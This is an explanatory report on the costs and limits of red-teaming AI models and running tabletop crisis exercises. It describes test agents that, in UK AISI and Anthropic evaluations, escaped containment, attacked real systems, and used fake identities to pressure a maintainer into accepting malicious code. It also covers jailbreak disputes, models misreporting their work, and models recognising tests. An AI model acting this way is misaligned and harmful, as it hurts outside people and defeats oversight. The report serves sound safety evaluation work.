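The code gives only one number for testing time, and gives it as an example: "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". Outside evaluators can get much less time than that. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 weekdays from first access to final report, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Neither case proves a breach of the code, because a team can work faster when it reuses established methods, and the developer's own staff may have had longer.

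Most of the other terms depend on the words "adequate" and "appropriate". This flexibility is sensible, since a test of biological knowledge and a test of hacking need different equipment. But it lets the developer, which pays for delays and has its own launch date, be the first to judge what is enough. The term on engineering support may be the most useful, because a broken test environment can make a dangerous model look harmless, and an outside team with a deadline may not have the time or access to notice.

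Developers who sign also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or unless they searched early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and found nobody qualified. The second exception allows for a possible shortage of experts.

The code does not cover the bank's application test or its board exercise. The bank can still apply the code's principle that a test plan should specify access and time as well as price, because a tester who waits eight days for a login loses much of a three-week engagement.

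### Containment as a cost

Testers who give a capable AI agent tools and a difficult hacking task have to make sure it attacks only the intended target. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case where containment was too weak. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

The institute had been comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. To measure what the models could do at full strength, it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

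In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Several of the causes were things the institute had not spent time on. It had not built live monitoring for the runs, so the behaviour, which began on 25 July, went on for three days before general security monitoring detected it. It had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

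The clean-up took scarce staff time, probably far more than building a monitor would have. The institute ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Its staff then reviewed every run, began auditing earlier tests and contacted GitHub, which hosted the project. They also planned an outside review by METR.

Anthropic faced similar demands after its models broke into real systems during tests in an outside partner's environment, which a misunderstanding had left connected to the internet. The company disclosed this on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that it reviewed more than 141,000 test records. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and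 built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic's rules for testing partners give a good idea of the work that containment adds to a campaign:

- Partners run cyber tests in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and check its configuration before every evaluation.
- They have the model look for ways out of the environment, and then try to escape, under close human supervision.
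- They confirm that the task is solvable, because agents that cannot solve it tend to look elsewhere.
- They state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that no access exists.
- They monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and a person receives an alert when a run goes out of bounds.

General spending on security does not guarantee any of this. In the spring, before these incidents, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company says this effort left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

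The monitoring rule can also conflict with the EU code, which bars developers from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test runs without express permission. This restriction protects the evaluators' independence, but someone has to monitor the runs. The contract should therefore specify whether the developer or the evaluator does so, and who can stop a test.

Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic restricted internet access for its internal evaluations after its models had, among other things, targeted government websites. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the tests less realistic. A real attacker's agent can download tools and look up new software flaws, so a test without the internet may underestimate what the model could do. UK AISI instead plans precise controls on what an agent can reach, which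 preserve more realism but take longer to build.

Containment is cheaper for the bank. Its test copy should send email only to test inboxes and connect to a payment system that cannot move money. The tabletop only needs every document and message marked as part of an exercise, so that nobody calls the real regulator about a fictional leak.

### The strain on human testers

Some red teamers spend hours provoking a model into producing violent, abusive or hateful material. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this differs from content moderation, in which workers mostly review what other people have made. A red teamer helps create the material, for example by adopting a white supremacist's coded language to see whether a model will write racist propaganda. Red teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic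 stress.

Knowing that the model is not a person may give red teamers only limited protection from stress. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a virtual learner, although they knew the learner was not real. The reaction was weaker when the learner communicated only through text, a setup closer to most red teaming.

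*AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, found that the better red teamers were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. One participant preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have invented them. Such lists are an easy way to help protect red teamers, but a team that uses only prepared prompts will miss attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

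No one knows how often testers suffer lasting harm. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes psychological research on red teamers as still limited. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) studied content moderators through clinical interviews and suggests only that red teaming could carry similar risks. In an early Anthropic study, red teamers felt positive about their tasks. The evidence justifies precautions, but there is too little of it to show which work best.

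Employers can warn testers about the content, let them refuse subjects and give them regular breaks. If nobody spends more than half the day on disturbing material, the team needs twice as many people to cover the same amount each day. Gillespie and colleagues add that testers may avoid a counselling service because they fear for their jobs or have demanding targets, so low use does not prove that few testers need it. Contract workers and volunteers may have no such service, and confidentiality agreements can prevent testers from speaking publicly about their conditions.

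The bank's testers will mostly read fake refund requests, so the risk to them is low. It would rise if they also tested how the assistant responds to customers in severe distress.

### An invented budget

The budget below is invented. It assumes hourly rates of $300 for outside specialists, $150 for employees, $600 for directors and executives, and $1 for each GPU. The pre-release campaign is for a small developer and lasts six weeks, with 12 outside specialists and 17 employees. The employees are six red teamers, eight engineers who repair safeguards, and three people who build and monitor the test environment. The other two exercises are the bank's.

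| | Pre-release campaign | Application test | Leadership tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside specialists | 2,880 hours | 180 hours | 56 hours |
| Employees | 4,080 hours | 140 hours | 40 hours |
| Directors and executives | 40 hours | None | 24 hours |
| Total hours | 7,000 | 320 | 120 |
| Computing | $200,000 | $1,000 | None |
| **Total cost** | **$1,700,000** | **$76,000** | **$37,200** |

In the campaign, repair and containment take 2,640 hours, or 38% of the total. A developer that budgets only for attackers will find many weaknesses but have too few people to fix them. The application test includes 60 hours to build the safe copy and 60 for repairs, also about 38% of the total.

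Each of the eight players in the tabletop spends two hours in the exercise and one in the meeting about the after-action report. Their 24 hours are a fifth of the hours worked but 39% of the cost. The budget doesn't cover corrections made after the exercise, such as the drill in which engineers cut the assistant's access to accounts.

An extra hour is worth most in a different place in each exercise.

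In a pre-release campaign, the best purchase is an hour of an expert's time early on. It costs as much as 300 GPU hours here, but UK AISI's experts often needed only hours to develop jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had run a huge automated search. By the final week, an engineer's hour is more valuable, because finding a flaw does little to protect the new model's users if nobody has time to fix it.

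**Application test.** The bank gets the most value from a $150 hour with a payment engineer before the attacks begin. The testers needed 50 runs and a search of the logs to discover the missing check on small refunds, which the engineer might have mentioned at the first meeting.

For a leadership tabletop, more preparation is much better value than a longer session. A third hour would cost $5,400 for the time of the eight players, the facilitator, the observer and the engineer. The same money would buy 18 more hours of the facilitator's preparation. Having the engineer spend an hour checking the scenario beforehand could keep half the session from being wasted.

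Other assumptions would change the totals considerably. A large developer would spend many times more on its campaign, and a bank that already had a good test copy would save 60 hours. The advice about the extra hour depends less on prices than on what each exercise lacks.

### What automation makes cheaper

Software can now vary an attack and rerun it cheaply. Aona AI's monthly prices for continuous testing start at a fifth of its lowest price for a single engagement. Software can also review the results first, as when UK AISI scanned its test records automatically before experts examined them.

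Automated testing produces findings faster than people can judge them. In early 2026, Anthropic's automated reviews flagged faulty environments used to train its models, but a person had to judge each flag, and problems arrived faster than staff could fix them. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A company that buys an automated attacker should therefore budget for people to check its reports and fix the problems it finds.

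More runs also increase the need for containment. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, a team that runs it 20 times will probably not see it, but a team that runs it 5,000 times should expect about five cases and needs a monitor in place before the first one.

Automation can spare testers some of the most disturbing work because a model can write the abusive prompts and sort the answers. Gillespie and colleagues warn that automation may also make the remaining testers less visible and divert money from supporting them. If the software passes on only the worst or most ambiguous cases, harmful material could make up a larger share of what those testers see.

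For a tabletop exercise, a language model can write injects, play the journalist or the supplier, and draft the after-action report from the observer's notes. This could save the facilitator many hours, although the engineer still has to check the scenario. It saves the directors almost no time, because they are there to practise making the decisions themselves.

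## What red-team results can and cannot show

A successful attack that testers can repeat proves that a weakness exists, but a search that finds nothing proves much less, because the weakness may be somewhere the testers did not look. Hidden text in a PDF led the bank's assistant to request a fraudulent refund in 7 of 50 runs, which showed that the bank had a problem, however well the assistant handled other documents. If the testers had not tried PDFs, they might have seen no failures even though the assistant had the same weakness.

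Two formulas quantify this asymmetry. They help people plan tests and interpret the results, but both depend on assumptions that do not hold for real attackers.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, that is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%.

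| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a developer makes an attack ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker who can try ten times as often can expect as many successes as before. Limiting the number of attempts is one reason to close accounts that keep triggering classifiers.

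The second formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result. If the true failure rate is p, n random trials will all be clean with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

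After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The bank's 50 runs per attack are weaker evidence, because even if all 50 are clean, the rate could be as high as 6%. The bank has better evidence for its payment check, which is ordinary software. An engineer can read the code and confirm that it compares the two accounts every time.

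### Why attackers break the assumptions

The first formula treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed. It can understate the danger if an attacker learns from each blocked attempt, because the next one then has a better chance. It can also overstate the danger if an attacker keeps repeating the same attack. Imagine that 1% of possible attacks work every time and the other 99% never work. Someone who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while someone who picks 100 different attacks at random has about a 63% chance. If one of those attacks succeeds, the attacker can reuse it and it will work every time.

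An average success rate of 1% can occur in both situations, so a useful test report gives the number of different attacks as well as the number of attempts.

The 3/n bound assumes that trials are drawn at random and resemble future use. Testers who run 300 known attacks are sampling only what they already know, so the bound doesn't cover an attack that someone else invents. It accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for an attacker who deliberately searches for weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 5's much worse results against Gray Swan's retrained attacker show how far off an earlier estimate can be.

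### A thousand hours of testing on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, there was strong public evidence that its cyber safeguards worked. The news site SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also said that thousands of hours of red teaming by the US government, UK AISI and other organisations had found none (Quartz, 2026).

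The details in the system card make the evidence more limited. By 5 June, Anthropic and Gray Swan had received about 100,000 attempts in the public part of the bounty, which Anthropic estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They found two jailbreaks, each limited to one of the simpler tasks. In a private competition on Fable 5, testers made 2,000 submissions and none succeeded.

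The 3/n rule would give an almost meaningless upper bound of 0.15% for the success rate on Fable 5, because the submissions were not random draws and many may have been variations on the same few ideas. Participants also lacked tools that a real attacker could have. They could not connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out heavy automation, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists these limits in the card.

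Other testers worked under different conditions:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run, with the ability to rewind | Completed 5% of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | Failed to obtain ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack to the launch safeguards | Exploited a Firefox flaw and completed several simpler tasks, but found no universal jailbreak |
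| UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Obtained answers to single harmful questions, then sometimes several steps of a longer attack |

UK AISI had not reliably completed long tasks by launch, but it was still testing and thought further changes to its attack might succeed. A few experts got further in days than the public did in 100,000 attempts, although the two groups attacked slightly different systems. Readers can therefore learn little from the number of hours in a test unless they also know who did the testing and what tools they had.

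### The dispute over the bypass

Within days of Fable 5's launch, a pseudonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of the model and published screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and other sensitive subjects. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that the hacker had overcome only the model's own refusals, and that the separate classifiers guarding against the most dangerous uses still worked. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public.

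*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, stated without qualification that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

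In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that Amazon's technique had worked but called it minor. Its own tests showed that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests.

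Whether anyone had jailbroken Fable 5 depends on the definition:

| What counts as a jailbreak | Pliny's announcement | Amazon's report | UK AISI's interim result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system answers a request it normally refuses or blocks | Yes, for any answers that came from Fable 5 | Yes | Yes |
| The answer also gets past the classifiers | No, according to Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| The answer gives an attacker help that other tools could not | No, according to Anthropic | No, according to Anthropic | Not reported |
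| One technique works on most harmful tasks, including long ones | Not shown | Not shown | Not by launch |

Schneier's verdict fits the first definition, and Anthropic's reply to Pliny relies on the second and third. Anthropic's announcement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak uses only the third. As far as the company knew, that announcement was still true on 30 June. But a customer who took it to mean the safeguards would stop every forbidden request would have been wrong within days.

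The meaning of "universal jailbreak" varies between documents. An earlier Anthropic document defines universal jailbreaks as techniques that extract detailed and accurate information for most questions within a domain. The Fable 5 card uses the term for techniques that unblock most or all cyber tasks, some of which require long series of actions. UK AISI's first jailbreak, which drew out answers to single questions, might meet the older definition but not the newer one.

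OpenAI's initial check for GPT-5.6 was even less strict, because an attack qualified if it produced forbidden answers to several requests. The label alone therefore cannot show that Fable 5's safeguards were stronger, although UK AISI did complete long tasks with some of its GPT-5.6 jailbreaks. UK AISI also warned against comparing its Fable 5 results directly with its tests of other models' safeguards.

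The stricter definition makes sense because serious cyberattacks take many steps, but it also makes it easier for a developer to announce that testers found nothing. The announcement should include the definition, and preferably the most serious attack that didn't meet it.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic responded to the dispute with a draft severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic bases the rating on four scores:

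| Score | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing tools do not offer | The model does expert-level work that could cause severe harm |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
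| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for instance if the jailbreak cannot be fixed soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have received a serious rating, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

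If Anthropic's comparisons with other models are correct, Amazon's finding would probably also be rated CJS-0. That rating is sensible for engineers deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but less useful for judging whether the safeguards are reliable, since a technique that produces harmless output now may produce dangerous output later. The breadth score partly addresses this concern, but under the draft rules, scoring stops before breadth is considered if the capability gain is zero.

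Because the baseline moves, the same leak from Fable 5 receives a lower rating when competitors release stronger models, even though attackers have more help available overall. A developer rating its own product also has an interest in which tools are chosen for comparison. The rule against lowering a rating gives some protection, but an outside assessor would give more.

### How often ordinary use goes wrong

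Red teamers look for inputs that make a model fail, so the share of their attempts that succeed cannot show how often the model fails for ordinary users. OpenAI estimates that frequency by replaying past conversations through a new model before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this method as a complement to red teaming.

The method has five steps:

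1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, from users who allow this use of their data, and removes identifying details.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Automated graders count the replies that break each rule, and the resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders examine real conversations, so that OpenAI can check the forecast.

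A red team could find hundreds of ways to make GPT-5.6 Sol write abuse and still have no basis for estimating how often the model would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate it, or about 8,600 in 100 million turns.

To check the simulation, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through the same model and compared the results with its original responses. The median error across categories of forbidden content was a factor of 1.2. An error of that size would put the true rate of harassment between about 7.2 and 10.3 per 100,000. For misaligned conduct, such as misrepresenting whether the model had finished a task, the median error was a factor of 1.5. These figures measure only faults in the simulation and do not account for the possibility that people will use the new model differently.

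The more demanding check compares forecasts with what happened after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI models. In 13 cases, the frequency of a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and OpenAI's usual collections of difficult prompts did so in 7.

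Replay did less well against the simple guess that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that guess in only 11 of 20 categories, partly because many rates had barely changed. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

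Random sampling makes the 3/n rule much more suitable here than in a bug bounty. A million clean conversations would put the failure rate below about 3 in a million, if the graders catch every failure and future conversations resemble the old ones. Even that rate may be too high for a catastrophic failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. By the first formula, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including such a failure.

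Replay also reveals almost nothing about new attackers. Past conversations may include people who tried to break the old model, but nobody in them is reacting to the new model's safeguards. Replay misses uses of new abilities for a similar reason, because people could not use the old model for things it was unable to do.

The bank could use the same method on a smaller scale. Before accepting a model update from its supplier, it could replay 3,000 old customer emails through the test copy and have staff check the answers. This might well have caught the fault in the tabletop scenario, since the ordinary mail included ambiguous requests from accountants. It would not have revealed the PDF attack unless someone had already tried it. Even 3,000 correct replies would be consistent with an error rate of 0.1%, or six wrong answers a day for an assistant that handles 6,000 emails.

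### When a model suspects a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason, which makes the test poor evidence of what it will do in real use. It may also act carelessly because it treats the situation as fake, in which case the test makes it look worse than it would be in real use.

This problem mostly affects tests of a model's own conduct. If a red teamer gets a working exploit out of a model, the exploit works whatever the model believed about the situation. But how much a clean result in a sabotage test shows depends on whether the model believed the situation was real.

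In UK AISI's sabotage tests, GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of being aware of the test in 3.2% of cases when it started a task from scratch and in 9% when it took over after sabotage had begun.

The test awareness that UK AISI could see would not by itself have hidden much sabotage. Even if Sol behaved perfectly in the 9% of cases where it visibly recognised the test, the sabotage rate in the other 91% would be about 1.1%, compared with about 1% overall. Awareness that never appears in the model's writing is a bigger concern, because testers cannot make the same correction for it.

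This makes Apollo Research's results harder to interpret. In its tests, Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have suspected a test less often, or it may only have mentioned its suspicion less often. OpenAI also found that Sol could control its written reasoning slightly better than GPT-5.5 when instructed to, succeeding in 1.3% of cases against 0.4% at a similar length. This is a small reason for caution about the lower 16% figure, although UK AISI found no evidence that this ability currently defeats monitoring of the model's reasoning.

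A model that recognises a test may still misunderstand its purpose. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. Such a mistake might lead a model to change its behaviour in ways that testers do not expect and cannot easily correct for.

To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, often from simple clues such as exam-style questions. They mistook only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones for tests. Yet GPT-5.2 had mentioned being tested in only 26.8% of tests for scheming. How often a model mentions being tested is therefore a poor guide to how many tests it could recognise.

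Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5 for signs that the model suspected it was in a test, and found that it did not always write this suspicion down. The company thought this probably had not seriously distorted its overall conclusions about the model's conduct, but expects the problem to become more important.

Replay largely avoids the problem because it uses real conversations. But few ordinary conversations include an opportunity for a model to sabotage safety research, so testers have to stage such situations, and the staging can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

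### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk comes close to security theater, meaning visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They examined six exercises, including those on GPT-4 and Bing Chat and the public event at DEF CON, along with 104 research papers.

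The exercises differed so much in their goals, testers and methods that a regulator could learn very little from the statement "we red-teamed the model". Some testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, and left harder ones alone. Specific harmful examples were published from only three of the six exercises, and none came with a full account of its cost. Testers found problems in every exercise, but no company withheld its model as a result. Accounts of the repairs were often too vague for readers to tell whether the company had solved the problems.

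Feffer and colleagues also saw a conflict of interest. A company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, and outsiders who might recommend it usually cannot enforce it, so the exercise can become a stamp of approval.

Feffer and colleagues, who are critics of red teaming, concede that they could see only what companies made public, and that companies may use it effectively in private. They also found that, in every case, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Developers can argue that red teaming shouldn't be judged by whether a model is withheld, because a good red team leads to repairs that make a release safer. They can also defend some secrecy, since a full description of a working jailbreak would help attackers.

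These are good reasons to think red teaming is useful, but they do not answer the complaint that outsiders could not tell a thorough exercise from a token one. Keeping attacks secret also does not justify withholding the costs, which Feffer and colleagues consider relatively safe to publish.

They proposed four items that every report should include at a minimum. The 2026 system cards for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 meet some of them:

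| Minimum item | GPT-5.6 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used | GPU hours and the length of outside testing, but no costs | Numbers of attempts and approximate hours or days for several teams, but no costs |
| Success against goals set beforehand | Thresholds for dangerous abilities, but no pass mark for resistance to jailbreaks | An expectation that the safeguards would last several days against top experts |
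| Repairs that followed | Before-and-after results for one attack, and a commitment to block the others that testers reported | Use of automated attacks to train the classifiers |
| Other evaluations | Extensive | Extensive |

This is far more than most of the six earlier exercises disclosed. The companies published facts that weakened their own case, including that Anthropic's public bounty used a different model and that UK AISI kept breaking GPT-5.6's safeguards. The criticism that red teaming is theater now applies more to some of the short announcements than to the cards behind them.

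The second item is still the weakest. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. UK AISI needed a few hours to get answers to single questions and about two more days to get parts of longer attacks, so whether the classifiers met that expectation depends on what counts as a break. The card also doesn't commit Anthropic to any specific action if the safeguards fail sooner than expected.

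Red-team findings can now delay or interrupt a release, though none did in the six exercises. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, and Amazon's report led to a government order that took Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks, over a finding that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Developers could begin to set one by publishing, before testing starts, how they define a serious jailbreak and what result would make them postpone the launch.

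## What tabletop exercises can and cannot show

The results of a tabletop exercise are harder to check than a red team's working attack, which engineers can run again. Directors can't repeat their discussion in the same way because they now know the scenario. Organisers also often present three different claims about what an exercise achieved as if they were one.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
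| The exercise revealed a gap in a plan | Someone checks the plan, contract or system afterwards and finds the gap there |
| It taught the players something | Players perform better than before, and still do so months later |
| It improved the response to a real crisis | People who took part respond better than similar people who did not, or records trace a decision in the crisis back to the exercise |

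A single session can reveal a gap, such as the confusion at the bank over who can order a shutdown. If a session reveals no gaps, that is much weaker evidence that none exist, as with red teaming. Evidence that an exercise improved the response to a later crisis is the rarest of the three, since few organisations hold an exercise and then face a similar crisis.

### Three governments, one scenario

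The most detailed recent evidence on how governments might handle an AI crisis comes from exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes these exercises, which RAND Europe developed with UK AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet.

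In the first of the scenario's two turns, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safety constraints and that anyone could download and run, so any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

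Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased account of its risks. National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, which made it hard to decide what to protect first. The officials found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. They suggested using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information from developers.

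Each government can easily verify the finding on thresholds by checking whether it has a written threshold that covers AI. The finding on the developer's account is harder to interpret because FlowGPT does not exist, so the players could know only what the organisers had written about it. The sessions showed how much this dependence hampers decisions, but not how well the German government, for example, could evaluate a real model. That would require examining its agencies' staff, equipment and access to models.

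Similar discussions in three countries suggest that the problems do not come from the habits of one government, but they give much less evidence of how common the problems are. Suppose RAND Europe had picked three governments at random and found that all three lacked a threshold. If a share p of all governments lack one, the chance of this result is p<sup>3</sup>, which is 5% when p is about 0.37. This result would therefore be consistent with a problem that affects little more than a third of governments. The real sessions are weaker evidence than this, because RAND Europe did not choose the countries at random and any flaw in the scenario would have affected all three.

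The sessions also cannot show how likely such a crisis is, because the organisers decided in advance that it would happen. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a separate *Infinite Potential* report, cover four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario. Repeating a scenario gives a better idea of how differently groups react to the same events, but not of how likely those events are.

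### What players say they learned

Researchers have most closely studied exercises for health emergencies. A 2017 scoping review of 86 studies, led by Skryabina, found that after exercises, health workers knew more about procedures, felt more confident and better understood their roles. It was unclear whether these gains last or lead to a better response, and only a few studies had looked at real emergencies.

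Most of this evidence is self-reported by participants. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies with lessons for designing exercises. Thirteen evaluated actual exercises, and 12 of those used participant surveys, self-evaluations or feedback. The people who developed an exercise often also drew the lessons from it. Only six of the 15 studies gave enough detail to meet more than half of the review's quality criteria.

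The Kirkpatrick model, a common model discussed by Chambers and colleagues, evaluates training at four levels: whether people liked it, what they learned, whether they behave differently, and what results follow. A typical exercise survey measures only whether people liked the exercise and what they think they learned. In *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, for example, more than 85% of players in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings* describes a better design, with questionnaires before and after the session. Players' self-reported readiness rose significantly, but the study did not evaluate whether they changed their practice.

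There is even less research on cybersecurity tabletops. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) screened 140 papers for *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* and found 14 that met their criteria. Only three dealt with assessing the people involved, and one of those was about facilitators' mistakes. Only one gave a structured method for scoring players, in which observers rate whether each action is timely, accurate, relevant, complete and cost-effective. Six papers evaluated the exercise itself, mostly through discussion or surveys. The review covers only academic work from one database, and companies may have better unpublished data.

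Direct observation can produce very different results from a questionnaire. CIDRAP's *Using fake avian flu patients, researchers show need for faster action* reports on surprise drills in which people posing as patients arrived at health facilities. Staff screened for symptoms in 93% of cases but asked about exposure to avian flu in only 10%. A survey could easily have missed this omission, because staff who remember screening the patient may believe they followed the whole procedure.

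### The Manchester Arena bombing

In March 2017, health services in Manchester held two exercises on a mass casualty attack. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop for 108 people, mainly commanders. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff responded in real time to a simulated bombing and gun attack with 187 casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed medical treatment.

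Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks that year, 79 of them in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. Those who had taken part felt better prepared by their training (an average rating of 3.61 against 3.06), but rated their own performance about the same (4.06 against 3.94). The two groups did not differ significantly in how clear their roles were or how well their organisations had coordinated.

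This comparison may understate the benefit, because staff who missed the exercises worked beside colleagues who had attended, and one interviewee said some of them were grateful for it. It may also overstate it, since people who believe in exercises may be more likely to attend them and to answer a survey about them. Both the survey and the interviews rely on what responders remembered months later, although Skryabina and colleagues call their evidence "objective".

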